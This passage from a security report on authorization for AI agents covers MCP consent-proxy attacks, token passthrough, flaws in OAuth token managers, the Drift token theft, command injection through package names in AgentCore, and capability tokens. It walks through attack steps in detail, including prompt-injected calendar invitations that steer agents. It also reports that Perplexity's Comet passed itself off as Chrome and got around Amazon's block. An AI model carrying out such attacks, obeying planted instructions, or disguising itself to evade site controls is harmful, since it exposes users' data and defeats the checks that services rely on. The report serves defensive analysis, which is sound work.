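4. Maya clicks the link, and her browser sends the cookie along.
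5. The authorization server recognises the cookie and skips the consent screen.
6. The proxy creates an authorization code for the new client and sends it to the attacker's address.
7. The attacker exchanges the code for an access token to the proxy.
8. The attacker uses the planning service through the proxy, with Maya's permissions.

This involves no language model. Maya agreed to let the proxy act for her own agent, but the authorization server treated her consent as covering every client behind the proxy.

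The fix is for the proxy to ask the user for consent. For each user, the proxy must keep a list of approved clients and check it before contacting the outside service. If the client is new, the proxy shows a page with the client's name, the permissions it is requesting and the address that will receive the code. Maya would then see that an unfamiliar client was requesting access to her plans. The proxy must also reject any return address that doesn't exactly match the one the client registered.

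A consent page isn't enough by itself. Obsidian Security found that an attacker could start the process, approve the proxy's consent page themselves, and then copy the next link, which led to the outside service. A victim who clicked the copied link would never see the proxy's page. To prevent this, the proxy uses an old defence against cross-site request forgery. It ties a random value to the browser in which someone gave consent and rejects any response that comes back through a different browser. The Model Context Protocol guide now requires this check. It also requires stricter cookie settings, because an attacker who controls another page under the company's domain might otherwise plant a matching cookie in the victim's browser.

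The payment company Square had a consent page on its MCP server but was still vulnerable to the copied-link attack. In Obsidian Security's demonstration, one click by a user who had previously approved the server gave the attacker access to merchant profiles, transaction history and bank account details. Square's first fix restricted the return addresses that new clients could register but didn't cover existing clients, so the attack still worked through them.

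Obsidian Security reported this and similar flaws in July and August 2025, and the vendors fixed them in late September. MCP's maintainers added guidance on the problem that November. Supporters of OAuth can cite the episode as fair evidence for their view, since the fix was a technique web developers had used for years. But established practice is evidently hard to apply, because Square had thought about consent and still left a way to bypass it.

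### Tokens for one service only

An ordinary access token works for anyone who holds it, so it matters which services accept it. Suppose one authorization server issues tokens for both a company's document store and its lunch-ordering service, and each token grants general permission to read a user's data. If the document store doesn't check that a token was issued for it, someone who breaks into the lunch service can collect employees' tokens and use them to read those employees' documents.

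Audience binding prevents this by marking a token for one named service, so all other services should refuse it. MCP does this with an OAuth extension called resource indicators. The client gives the address of the MCP server it wants to reach when it asks for authorization and again when it collects the token. The authorization server records that address as the token's audience, and the MCP server must reject any token with a different audience. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* requires clients and MCP servers to follow these steps but notes that the extension helps only when the authorization server supports it. An outside company may run that server, and MCP's maintainers can't make the company upgrade it.

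Token passthrough breaks this arrangement. It occurs when an MCP server accepts a token without checking that the token was issued for that server, then forwards it to another service. The second service may treat the token as already validated by the MCP server, or treat the request as the MCP server's own, and so become a confused deputy. Its logs may also attribute the request to the wrong party, which makes an attack harder to investigate.

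MCP forbids token passthrough, so an MCP server that needs another service must obtain a separate token from that service's authorization server. One company in Obsidian Security's research ignored the rule, and the tokens its MCP server gave clients also worked on the company's internal interface. An attacker who stole one could bypass the MCP server and any checks it made.

Obsidian Security also lists the ban as one reason companies built proxies with two layers of tokens. The ban, which is meant to prevent one kind of confused deputy, therefore encouraged the design that made another kind possible. The ban is still right, but rules that are sound individually can be hard to implement together.

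### What the July 2026 revision changed

A new revision of MCP went live on 28 July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Model Context Protocol (2026) describes six changes to authorization in its announcement of the release candidate. Two of them help to stop a client from confusing one authorization server with another:

- In a mix-up attack, a dishonest authorization server tricks a client into handing over a code that an honest one issued. If a response names its issuer, the client must now check that name before redeeming the code. Authorization servers should include the name, and a future version will tell clients to reject responses without it.
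- A client must use its credentials only with the authorization server that issued them. If a service moves to a different authorization server, the client has to register again.

The remaining changes mostly help existing systems work together. For example, a client that registers dynamically must specify whether it is a web or desktop application, because some authorization servers defaulted to web and rejected desktop applications.

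Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) also deprecates dynamic client registration, one of the four conditions for the proxy attack. The preferred replacement is a Client ID Metadata Document, which uses a web address as the client's identifier. The document at that address lists the client's name and permitted return addresses. This ties the client to a domain that somebody controls, but an attacker can publish such a document too, so a proxy would still need to ask for consent. The document also can't by itself stop one program on a user's computer from impersonating another.

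The change will take time to have an effect. Dynamic registration remains available for authorization servers that don't support the documents, and the protocol's policy guarantees at least twelve months between deprecation and removal. Before the July revision, Obsidian Security tested 78 MCP authorization servers and found that only three supported the documents.

The revision also removed sessions from the protocol, so a server that needs to keep data between requests, such as the contents of a shopping cart, now gives the agent an identifier to send back. If the server makes the old mistake of accepting the identifier without checking who sent it, a stranger who guesses it can change someone else's cart. The Model Context Protocol guide says servers should tie each identifier to the user named in the verified token.

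The July revision kept much of the design of the November 2025 Model Context Protocol specification, which already required resource indicators and audience checks and banned token passthrough. The November version also made authorization optional, and the July list of changes includes no change to that.

Tabata acknowledges that the revision introduces no fundamentally new concepts and treats this as support for the view. *MCP’s Auth Hardening*, by the security vendor Tigera, calls all six changes worth making but points out that agent identity, authorization of individual requests, delegation and audit remain outside the specification, so companies that deploy agents have to handle them on their own. Tigera may benefit if those companies buy products to do so, but its description of the specification's limits agrees with the official list of changes.

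### Attacks on shared OAuth platforms

Many developers build agents on a platform, such as Microsoft's Copilot Studio, that manages OAuth tokens for them. The platform's token manager stores users' tokens and supplies them when an agent needs them. *Back to the Future*, which Luo, Wang and colleagues presented at the 2025 Black Hat security conference, showed that this arrangement had revived attacks that OAuth's designers had dealt with years earlier.

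OAuth treats the client as a single party. On these platforms, the agent and the token manager share the client's work, and the standards don't specify how they should coordinate. Each platform therefore created its own method, and many had mistakes.

One of the attacks closely resembles the MCP proxy attack. A platform registers once with a service such as Dropbox and uses the same client ID for many developers' agents. After a user approves one agent, Dropbox may approve another automatically, even if an attacker built it. The researchers recommend registering a separate client ID for each agent, unless the platform's owner runs them all.

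In another attack, the token manager fails to track which agent an authorization code belongs to. The researchers demonstrated this on Copilot Studio. The victim's agent accepted logins only from the victim's organisation, and the attacker's agent was set to send authorization codes to the attacker's server. When the victim clicked a link that started a login for the attacker's agent, the token manager sent that server a code that was valid for the victim's agent. The attacker could then access the restricted agent as the victim and use its data and tools.

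Microsoft rated the flaw "Important" and fixed it. As a general remedy, the researchers propose giving every tool in every agent a unique return address. The token manager can then use the address to match each arriving code to its agent and tool.

The team found 16 vulnerable instances across seven services, including some that let one user of an agent attack another. Several were still unfixed at the time of the presentation.

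Some of the fixes were also hard to get right. A token manager should check that the same person starts and finishes a login, which it can do by sending the browser back to the agent. But if an attacker can change the address for that last step, the browser delivers the code to the attacker. The researchers combined this weakness with a second flaw to steal Outlook email through Microsoft's Power Automate. For agents inside messaging apps, a browser can't easily return the user to a particular conversation, so Copilot Studio asks these users to copy a PIN into the chat.

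The research only partly supports the view. The remedies are familiar, but the standards didn't cover the split between agent and token manager, so developers couldn't have avoided the flaws just by following the standards. Two of the researchers helped write a proposed update to OAuth's security guidance for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards. Supporters of OAuth would expect its gaps to be closed this way, although the vulnerable platforms were already in use.

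### Letting an employer decide

The proxy attack exploits consent that a user has already given. Asking for consent more often may lead people to approve requests without reading them. The Agentic AI Foundation calls this "consent fatigue" and describes it as a serious security risk. An employer may also have no record of which services its employees have connected to their agents.

In *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026) propose that the employer's identity provider, the system through which employees log in to their work applications (Okta, for example), should mediate access. The proposal combines existing OAuth standards, including token exchange, and gives an AI agent as one of its examples. They don't claim that OAuth can solve every problem with agents, but their proposal shows how much they think existing components can do.

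Suppose Maya's employer lets its staff use a scheduling agent with the project-planning service. The process works as follows:

1. Maya logs in to the agent's application through her employer's identity provider. The application receives a signed statement of who she is.
2. The application sends this statement back to the identity provider and asks for a grant addressed to the planning service's authorization server.
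3. The identity provider checks the employer's policy, such as which groups may use the service, and issues a signed, short-lived grant.
4. The planning service's authorization server validates the grant, applies its own rules and issues an access token.
5. The application presents the token to the planning service.

Maya doesn't see a separate consent screen for the planning service, but the service still controls what access it gives. The application can't reuse the grant with a different authorization server. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, the guide to the MCP version, adds that an employer can withdraw access in one place when somebody leaves.

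This would make the proxy attack harder. Access no longer depends on a cookie from an earlier approval, and the identity provider should refuse a client that the employer hasn't approved. But Maya loses the screen where she could have refused a permission. According to the Model Context Protocol announcement of the extension, employees' servers will connect at first login with nothing to configure. If an administrator enables more services than Maya needs, a misled agent could reach more of her data than if she had connected each service herself.

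The draft recommends the grant only for confidential clients, meaning applications that can keep a credential secret. It directs other applications, including many that run on people's own devices, to the ordinary consent flow. It leaves for later work how to identify an agent separately from its user, which matters when one agent delegates to another.

The grant isn't yet a finished standard. Version 04, dated 21 May 2026, was an IETF working group draft due to expire on 22 November, because all such drafts expire after six months unless a new version replaces them.

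Companies have started using it anyway. Carleton (2026), in *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, declared the MCP extension stable on 18 June. Okta was the first identity provider to support it, Anthropic added it to Claude, and companies including Asana, Atlassian and Figma added it to their MCP servers. Parecki, who also wrote the original MCP proposal, *Enable enterprise IdP policy controls during MCP OAuth flows* (2025), works for Okta, which gains if businesses control their agents through identity providers. Other companies' adoption suggests that the design is useful to them too, but it doesn't show how well the design prevents attacks.

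### How many servers follow the rules

If established practice is enough, it matters how many people follow it. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, searched the internet for MCP servers and confirmed 7,973 live ones. They grouped them by how they checked who was connecting:

| Method | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
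| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

MCP makes authorization optional, and some servers offer nothing private, so the first row doesn't show that 40% of servers break the rules. Most of the open servers that the researchers sampled looked like tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's internal customer database. Anyone who connected to it could query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

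Zhou and colleagues then tested 119 of the OAuth servers in detail and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. Problems with dynamic client registration affected 96.6% of the servers. About two-thirds of them also acted as intermediaries to other services, which makes a proxy attack possible. The researchers obtained nine CVE identifiers (entries in a public catalogue of security flaws) for problems they reported.

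These 119 servers weren't a random sample. The study included only servers that supported dynamic registration and could be tested from outside, which ruled out 316 behind strict company access controls. Better-protected servers were therefore more likely to be missing. The study also came out before the July revision. It shows that flaws were common among the servers an outsider could test, but the share across all OAuth servers could be considerably lower than 100%.

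Better defaults may help more than better instructions. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) compares servers hosted by Smithery, a company that puts its own OAuth gateway in front of them, with servers hosted elsewhere. None of the Smithery servers allowed access without authentication, while 35% of the others did. That percentage is imprecise because the second group was small, with only seven open servers. Still, the gateway is a plausible explanation for the difference, since it gives Smithery's customers authentication without requiring them to build it. But a mistake in a platform's design can affect every agent that uses it, as Luo and colleagues found with token managers.

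### Misled agents with valid tokens

Even with perfect compliance, the checks can show that a token is genuine and has reached the right service, but not why the agent made a request. Maya's calendar token and the owner's access in the GitHub demonstration would both pass.

Tabata's article doesn't discuss this objection. The security firm Doyensec, which criticises MCP's authorization as too complex, treats prompt injection as a separate problem from authorization. Its paper *The MCP AuthN/Z Nightmare* (2026) says that prompt injection needs a different approach, although strict input checks could prevent most of the harmful results the paper describes, such as an attacker running code on a server. A supporter of OAuth could accept this division. Authorization has never guaranteed that a program will use its permissions wisely, and the supporter could argue that it is meant to limit the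 damage when the program doesn't.

MCP's rules on step-up authorization show how this could work. Suppose Maya's agent begins with permission only to read her calendar. She asks what she has on tomorrow, and the hostile invitation leads the agent to try to edit her meetings. The server refuses because the token doesn't cover editing. The client may then ask for the extra permission, but Maya would normally see that request, and she would have good reason to refuse it because she had only asked a question about her calendar.

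This protection weakens as the agent does more work. Once Maya has let it create a single meeting, its token may also cover editing, and the protection would not stop the next hostile invitation. Under the July revision, clients should keep the permissions they have already requested when they ask for more. This saves users from approving the same thing repeatedly, but an agent tends to accumulate permissions over a long task.

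The agent may also start with broad permissions. Under the Model Context Protocol specification of November 2025, a client that isn't told which scopes it needs should request every scope the server lists. That list is meant to contain only the minimum for basic functions, but each server's developer is responsible for keeping it short.

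## The view that agents need managed identities of their own

A service that receives a valid OAuth token from an agent can check what the token allows. But the company whose data the agent opens may have no record of which agent holds the token, who is responsible for that agent or whether anyone still uses it. Many security specialists consider this lack of records the more urgent problem. They want each agent to have its own identity, with a named owner, narrow permissions and an end date, so that a company can manage its agents at least as carefully as its staff. Companies that sell identity software promote this view heavily and produce much of the evidence for it.

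### Accounts that belong to software

A non-human identity is an account, key or token that belongs to software and not to a person. The common kinds are:

- Service accounts, which are logins that programs use, for example to query a database.
- API keys, which are long strings that a program sends with its requests. Anyone who copies a key can usually use it, and many keys have no expiry date.
- OAuth grants, which are permissions that a user or administrator has given an application, along with the tokens that carry them.
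- Cloud roles, such as the ones that customers create at Amazon Web Services (AWS). The provider issues temporary credentials to software that uses the role and replaces them as they expire.

Companies had trouble keeping track of service accounts long before they had agents. Hartman, in *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*, argues that agents make the job harder. One agent may hold credentials for a cloud provider, an email system, a code repository and half a dozen other services. Each credential may be suitably narrow, but together they give the agent more access than any single service account was designed to have. An agent's needs also change with every task, so an administrator who has to set its permissions in advance will tend to grant whatever the most demanding task requires.

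Agents also add identities quickly. A conventional program connects to the systems its developers chose, but an employee can often connect an agent to a new service in a minute or two, and each connection leaves behind another token.

### From set-up to retirement

Hartman gives the example of an agent that helps run a company's cloud systems. It reads performance figures from AWS, queries a database, opens a ticket in Jira if something looks wrong and alerts the team on Slack. In the usual arrangement, it holds four long-lived credentials. Suppose a developer called Tom builds it.

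Tom doesn't yet know which tables the agent will need, so he gives its database account permission to read all of them. For Slack, he reuses an older tool's key. The key works immediately, but Slack's records no longer show whether the agent or the tool took an action.

He puts the four credentials in a configuration file. A colleague copies the file to a test server, the nightly backup copies it again, and somebody pastes an error message containing one of the keys into a support request. To replace that key, the company would have to find every program that depends on it.

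A year later Tom moves to another team. The personnel department updates his access but has no record of the agent. His successor could narrow the database permission, but she can't tell what that would break, so she leaves it alone.

When the company eventually replaces the agent, switching it off doesn't revoke its credentials. Someone has to cancel each one at the service that issued it, which requires an accurate list. Cline knew it had to revoke its old tokens and still deleted the wrong one.

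### Counts of identities and leaked secrets

The most quoted statistic in this debate is the ratio of machine identities to human ones. CyberArk's *2025 Identity Security Landscape* put it at 82 to one, and Entro Security's report on the first half of 2025 at 144 to one.

The two companies measured different things. CyberArk, which sells software for controlling powerful accounts, commissioned a survey of 2,600 people who make security decisions, many of whom were probably estimating. Entro, which sells tools for finding and managing non-human identities, used data from the systems of companies it works with, and companies that buy such tools may have more of these identities than most. The ratios also depend on what counts as an identity, since a program with one service account and three API keys could count as one or four. Both companies benefit from reporting a high ratio, and neither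 ratio separates out the identities that belong to AI agents.

Counts of leaked secrets have similar limits. GitGuardian, which sells software that scans code for exposed credentials, found 23.8 million new secrets in public code on GitHub in 2024, 25% more than the year before. The total includes every string its scanner recognised, from keys to live systems to keys for abandoned experiments. More usefully, GitGuardian found that 70% of the valid secrets it had detected in 2022 still worked when it checked again. Their owners had either not noticed the leak or not revoked the credential, which is the failure that advocates of managed identities most want to fix.

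Estimates for single attacks can be just as hard to interpret. In March 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM, a program that many companies use to send requests to different AI providers and that stores the keys for those providers. Hartman cites an estimate that the attack affected 500,000 corporate identities, but he doesn't say who made the estimate or what they counted as an identity.

### The theft of Drift's tokens

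The theft of tokens from Drift in August 2025 is better documented. Drift is an AI chatbot, owned by the sales software company Salesloft, that businesses put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Many businesses connected it to Salesforce, where they kept customer records, and Drift stored the OAuth tokens for those connections. An intruder in Drift's systems could therefore reach the records of many companies.

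The intrusion began months before anyone noticed it. The attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025, according to findings reported in Help Net Security's *Salesloft Drift data breach*. They downloaded material from several repositories, added a guest user and set up automated jobs. They also explored the Salesloft and Drift systems. Later they entered Drift's AWS environment and took Drift customers' tokens. The Hacker News (2025) reported in September that investigators did not know how the attackers had got into the GitHub account.

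*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is Google's account of what followed. From 8 August until at least 18 August, a group Google calls UNC6395 used the tokens to copy large amounts of data out of Salesforce. Salesforce accepted the tokens because they were genuine, so the group did not need to exploit a flaw in Salesforce itself.

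On 20 August, Salesloft announced that it had found a security issue in Drift and asked customers to reconnect it to Salesforce, which would invalidate the old tokens. Krebs on Security (2025) pointed out that Salesloft did not say in the alert that anyone had stolen the tokens. Customers learned of the theft from Google on 26 August. Two days later, Google added that the attackers had also taken tokens for Drift's email integration. It advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

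Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, but by the September report only 22 companies had confirmed it. Some of the 700 may have lost nothing, and the 22 exclude any affected companies that kept quiet or hadn't finished checking.

The stolen data contained further credentials, so a company could have to replace credentials it had never given to Drift. Cloudflare, which runs security and network services for websites, found 104 of its API tokens in the records taken from its Salesforce account. It saw no suspicious use of them but replaced them all.

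The attackers took the chatbot's tokens and used them directly. Nobody misled the chatbot, so this wasn't a confused deputy attack. But the case supports much of the argument for managing agents' credentials, because Drift held standing access to hundreds of companies, and those companies depended on Salesloft to notice a theft and explain it.

Short-lived tokens alone might not have helped much, because the attackers also stole refresh tokens, which they could exchange for new access tokens. A stronger defence is to tie each token to a private key, so that a thief who has only the token can't use it. But intruders inside Drift's environment might have been able to steal or use the keys too, depending on where the keys were kept.

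### A package name in Amazon's AgentCore

An attacker may also be able to reach an agent's credentials through the agent's tools. For example, Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, an AWS service for building and running agents, has a Code Interpreter that lets an agent run code in an isolated sandbox. If the agent needs other AWS services, the customer can attach a cloud role to the sandbox, and AWS supplies temporary credentials for that role.

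In *A Package Name Was All It Took*, Smith (2026) describes how Sergio Garcia, a researcher at the security company BeyondTrust, found a way to reach those credentials. Amazon's Python toolkit includes a function that installs extra software packages in the sandbox. The function checked each package name, placed it in an installation command and sent the whole command as text to be run.

The original check rejected names that contained any of five characters with special meanings in a command, but it allowed line breaks. Garcia could enter the name of a real package, start a new line and add his own command, which the sandbox then ran. If the customer had attached a role, Garcia's command could collect the role's temporary credentials.

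In April 2026, AWS replaced the list of banned characters with a pattern that every package name had to match. But the pattern allowed almost anything inside square brackets, which programmers use to request optional parts of a package, so Garcia put his command there. AWS fixed this in July by tightening the pattern and quoting each name so that the system treats it as plain text. Each flaw has its own entry in the public CVE catalogue, with a severity of 7.3 out of 10 on one version of the standard scale and 8.4 on a newer one.

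This resembles the Tymshare case, with a package name in place of the file name. A stranger who could influence the agent's choice of package might supply the name, and the attack would then run with the access of the customer's role. Smith's article reports no attacks on customers, and the flaw exposed credentials only where a customer had attached a role. BeyondTrust sells products that control privileged access, so the finding also helps its business.

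AWS was already following some of identity specialists' advice by giving the sandbox its own role and temporary credentials. Temporary credentials limit how long a thief can use one stolen set, but an attacker who can keep running commands in the sandbox may be able to steal the next set too. The damage then depends on what the role permits. A role that can read one folder gives an attacker much less access than one that a developer like Tom has made broad to save time.

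### What the advocates propose

The basic remedy is to stop agents from acting under someone else's identity. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a paper from the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, warns against letting an agent impersonate its user. If Maya's scheduling agent logs in to her calendar as Maya, the calendar's records don't show which edits were hers and which were the agent's. The paper recommends explicit delegation, in which the token identifies both the agent and the person it acts for. It describes existing standards as adequate for simple cases within one organisation, but less so when agents work across organisations or pass work to other agents.

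An identity also needs an owner. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID records agents in the same kind of directory that companies use for employees, and lets a company assign each agent a human sponsor, who is responsible for decisions about the agent's access and whether to keep it. In the example above, a sponsor's departure would give the company a reason to review the agent, and the record would help it find what to switch off. But the directory only helps with registered agents, and an API key in Tom's configuration file may never appear there.

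Hartman would go further and keep long-lived credentials away from agents altogether. He proposes a credential broker, a separate service that gives an agent temporary access for one action at a time. His design, the Credential Broker for Agents, divides the work between a component that makes decisions and a component that holds credentials. For the agent that monitors cloud systems, it would work as follows:

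1. The agent proves which program it is with a cryptographic certificate tied to the environment it runs in.
2. It describes what it needs, such as permission to read performance figures for one AWS account.
3. The deciding component checks the company's policy, the agent's usual behaviour and whether the requested access suits the task. If it approves, it signs the approval.
4. The component that holds the credentials verifies the signature and issues a token that allows only this access and expires after 60 seconds.
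5. The agent reads the figures. To query the database, it has to ask again.

The broker would approve low-risk requests automatically. It would send moderate ones to a person for approval, and for destructive or administrative actions that person would also have to pass a second login check. The design also plants fake credentials among the real ones. An agent has no legitimate reason to use a fake, so if one tried, the broker would revoke every credential the agent holds and alert the security team.

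A broker reduces risk but also concentrates it by giving attackers a single target. Hartman blames the scale of the LiteLLM theft on LiteLLM storing so many credentials in one place. He answers that an intruder in the broker's deciding component would find no credentials, and an intruder in the other component couldn't approve requests. This only partly addresses the risk, because someone who stole the stored credentials might be able to use them directly, without approval. The design is an early proposal to the IETF, and Hartman reports no results from using it.

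Official guidance is also at an early stage. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on agent identity through its cybersecurity centre. According to Hartman, the standards under consideration include OAuth and SPIFFE, a system that gives running software the kind of certificate his broker relies on. NIST asked for comments on the paper, which doesn't impose requirements. It also included prompt injection as a separate topic, asking how to prevent it and how to limit the harm afterwards.

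### Amazon's case against Perplexity

These proposals assume that the company running an agent wants others to recognise the agent. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, did not want this for the assistant in its web browser, Comet, which can shop on Amazon through the user's own account. Perplexity argued that a user's assistant should be indistinguishable from the user because it acts with the user's permissions, and that websites had no right to discriminate according to which AI someone used.

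Amazon's lawyer, Kaba (2025), took the opposite position in *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter of 31 October 2025. Kaba wrote that agents must identify themselves so that Amazon can monitor them and restrict those that put customers' data at risk, and cited reports that attackers could hijack Perplexity's Comet through prompt injection. Kaba also accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser and of releasing a version that evaded Amazon's block within 24 hours of its introduction in August.

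Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant off password-protected parts of Amazon's site. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, paused that order about a week later. The Ninth Circuit overturned the order on 4 August.

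The appeals court asked who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. Its answer depended on how Comet works, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains. Comet takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions. The user's computer then communicates with Amazon. On the evidence before it, the court found that Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly, so the user had accessed the site with Perplexity's help. The court described the assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026).

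On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, FindLaw reported. In the latest ruling, on 10 September, the court refused and left the August decision in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

No court in this case has decided whether an agent must identify itself. The August decision concerns a preliminary order under two hacking laws, and the judges wrote that a company with more control over its agent, or with servers that contact a website directly, might be liable. They added that Amazon can still regulate its customers' access through its terms of service. On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own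 servers contradicted.

Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, the previous evening, complaining that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had already said that Muse can use passwords from secure storage without seeing them. That would keep a password out of the model's context, but Muse could still act in the customer's account.

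Amazon's security argument is reasonable. A shop that can't tell an agent from a customer can't set a lower spending limit for agents or search its records for purchases that a hijacked agent made. But if agents identified themselves, Amazon could also exclude its competitors' products more easily, and one of its complaints is that agents bypass the personalised recommendations on its shopping pages. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman writes that website operators need the power to keep out hostile traffic but will claim more power than they need.

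An agent can identify itself while still using its user's login. Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signs its web requests using a proposed standard called Web Bot Auth. A website can check the signature against a public key to confirm that the agent sent the request. Cloudflare sells tools that help websites manage such traffic, so it would benefit if signing became normal. The signature identifies the agent but does not show the website what the user asked the agent to do.

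### What a misled agent can still do

Surapani and colleagues point out that knowing which agent made a request doesn't establish that the agent had authority to make it on a particular person's behalf. Even if Maya's scheduling agent had its own identity and a named sponsor, it could still follow the hostile invitation, and her calendar would still accept the edits.

The identity would help afterwards. The calendar's records would show that the agent made the changes, so Maya wouldn't have to work out whether she had made them herself. She could also disconnect that agent without disturbing her other applications. Investigators would still need a record of what the agent had read to trace the changes back to the invitation.

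Separate identities can also stop one failure from spreading. A narrower identity for each agent could have confined Zenity Labs' attack on Amazon's agent platform to the one public agent the researchers tricked. But a separate identity would have changed little for Meta's support assistant, because Meta already knew which system was handling the requests.

Hartman argues that with a broker, an attacker who compromises the monitoring agent gets one token, which allows reading performance figures and expires in under a minute. The attacker can't move on to the database or Slack because the agent doesn't yet hold credentials for them. This limits the damage from a stolen token, but if the attacker instead plants instructions in something the agent reads, the agent itself can ask the broker for the next credential.

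Suppose the planted text tells the agent to copy customer records from the database into a Slack channel that outsiders can read. Querying the database and posting on Slack are both part of the agent's job. The broker might detect an unusual table or channel, and a strict policy might forbid its use. Otherwise, the broker could approve both requests and issue a fresh token for each that covers only that action. The agent would never use the fake credentials, because the real ones would be enough. The broker also relies on the agent to describe the task, and an agent that has followed an attacker's instructions may describe the attacker's task as its own.

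## The view that permission should travel with each request

A credential broker can give a misled agent everything the attacker needs, because each request looks like part of the agent's job. Supporters of an older approach in computer security would require whoever names a resource to include the permission to use it in the same request. They start from Hardy's observation that one party named the file and another supplied the permission to write to it.

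### Access lists and capabilities

Most systems keep an access list for each resource, which records who may use it. A capability system instead gives each program a set of references, each of which carries permission to use what it points to. Many researchers regarded these as two ways of writing the same table, with programs as the rows and resources as the columns. Miller and colleagues call this the "Equivalence Myth". The table leaves out how a program refers to a resource. Under access lists, programs need a separate set of names, such as file names, and anyone can pass on a name without having permission to use the file. Miller and colleagues argue that if names and permissions take separate routes through a system, recombining them is likely to produce confused deputies.

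With capabilities, Tymshare's compiler would work as follows:

1. The staff give the compiler a capability for the statistics file.
2. The customer starts the compiler and passes it a capability for the output file.
3. The compiler uses the staff's capability to write statistics and the customer's to write debugging output.

Typing the billing file's name now achieves nothing, and the compiler doesn't need a list of forbidden files or even a record that the billing file exists.

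Capabilities also make it easier to give a program less than its user's full authority. Administrators usually write access lists for user accounts, because they can't keep up with every program that starts and stops. Each program then gets all of its user's permissions. In a capability system, each running copy of a program holds its own capabilities, so a user can start one with access to only one file.

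Critics objected that nobody could take a capability back. Miller and colleagues answered that the owner can hand out a capability for an intermediary that passes requests on to the real resource. When the owner switches the intermediary off, the capability stops working for everyone who received it.

Proponents of this view don't claim that sending permission with each request makes confusion impossible. A deputy must still keep track of what each capability is for, which requires understanding the context in which the capability arrived. The compiler's programmer can write each capability's purpose into the code, but a language model would have to keep track of it while reading text from strangers.

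### A mail token narrowed to one recipient and one hour

Capabilities began inside operating systems, but a token can do a similar job between online services. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduced a token that any holder can restrict without contacting the service that issued it. Each restriction, called a caveat, is a condition that a request must meet.

The design relies on HMAC, a function that combines a key and a message into a short code. Someone who has only the code can't work back to the key. Suppose that at two o'clock Maya wants an agent to send one email to Priya, and that her mail service supports macaroons:

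1. The mail service creates a token with a random identifier. Using a secret key $k$ that it never shares, it computes the signature $s_0 = \mathrm{HMAC}(k, \text{identifier})$. This token gives full access to Maya's mailbox, and her own software keeps it.
2. Her software adds the caveat "operation = send" and computes $s_1 = \mathrm{HMAC}(s_0, \text{"operation = send"})$.
3. It adds "recipient = priya@example.com" and computes $s_2$ in the same way, with $s_1$ as the key.
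4. It adds "time < 15:00" and computes $s_3$ with $s_2$ as the key.
5. It gives the agent the identifier, the three caveats and $s_3$, but none of the earlier signatures.
6. When the agent sends a message, the mail service uses $k$ to recompute the whole chain. It accepts the request if the result matches $s_3$ and the request meets every caveat.

To remove the time limit, the agent would need $s_2$, which it can't derive from $s_3$. Adding "time < 18:00" wouldn't help, because the earlier limit would still apply. But the agent could add another caveat and pass the narrower token to a helper.

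A caveat can also require fresh proof from another service, for example that Maya is still logged in. Someone who steals the token can use it, but only to write to Priya before three o'clock.

Only the mail service can verify this token, because only the mail service has $k$. Biscuit, a later format, uses public-key signatures instead, so any service with the issuer's public key can check a token. *AIP* (2026) builds on Biscuit to give agents tokens with a list of permissions, a spending limit and an expiry time. Each agent that passes a token on must also state the purpose.

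These formats stop a holder from widening a token but don't determine how narrow it should be at the start. Maya is unlikely to write caveats by hand for every request. *CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026) proposes choosing the limits automatically. Before any agent starts work, a small language model compares the user's request with descriptions of all available permissions and puts the closest matches into a macaroon.

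In tests with more than 3,100 possible operations, this removed 99.5% of the unnecessary permissions that agents would have had with the user's full access. It also missed at least one necessary permission in about 10% of requests.

Even a perfectly chosen token doesn't restrict what the agent writes. If Maya's agent can also read her files, a planted instruction could make it send Priya a confidential file. The limit on recipients gives no protection if the attacker is Priya or someone who can read her mail.

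### Which attacks capabilities prevent

Rajani and colleagues examined this weakness formally, using a small programming language in which they could prove what capabilities do. They consider an attacker who wants to change certain protected locations in memory. A program is free from confused deputy attacks if at least one of two conditions holds for each location:

- Nothing the attacker does affects its final value.
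- The attacker could have written that final value directly.

The definition exempts code that a programmer has marked as deliberately acting on someone else's behalf. Without this exemption, it would flag a compiler for calculating a customer's bill from the customer's own program.

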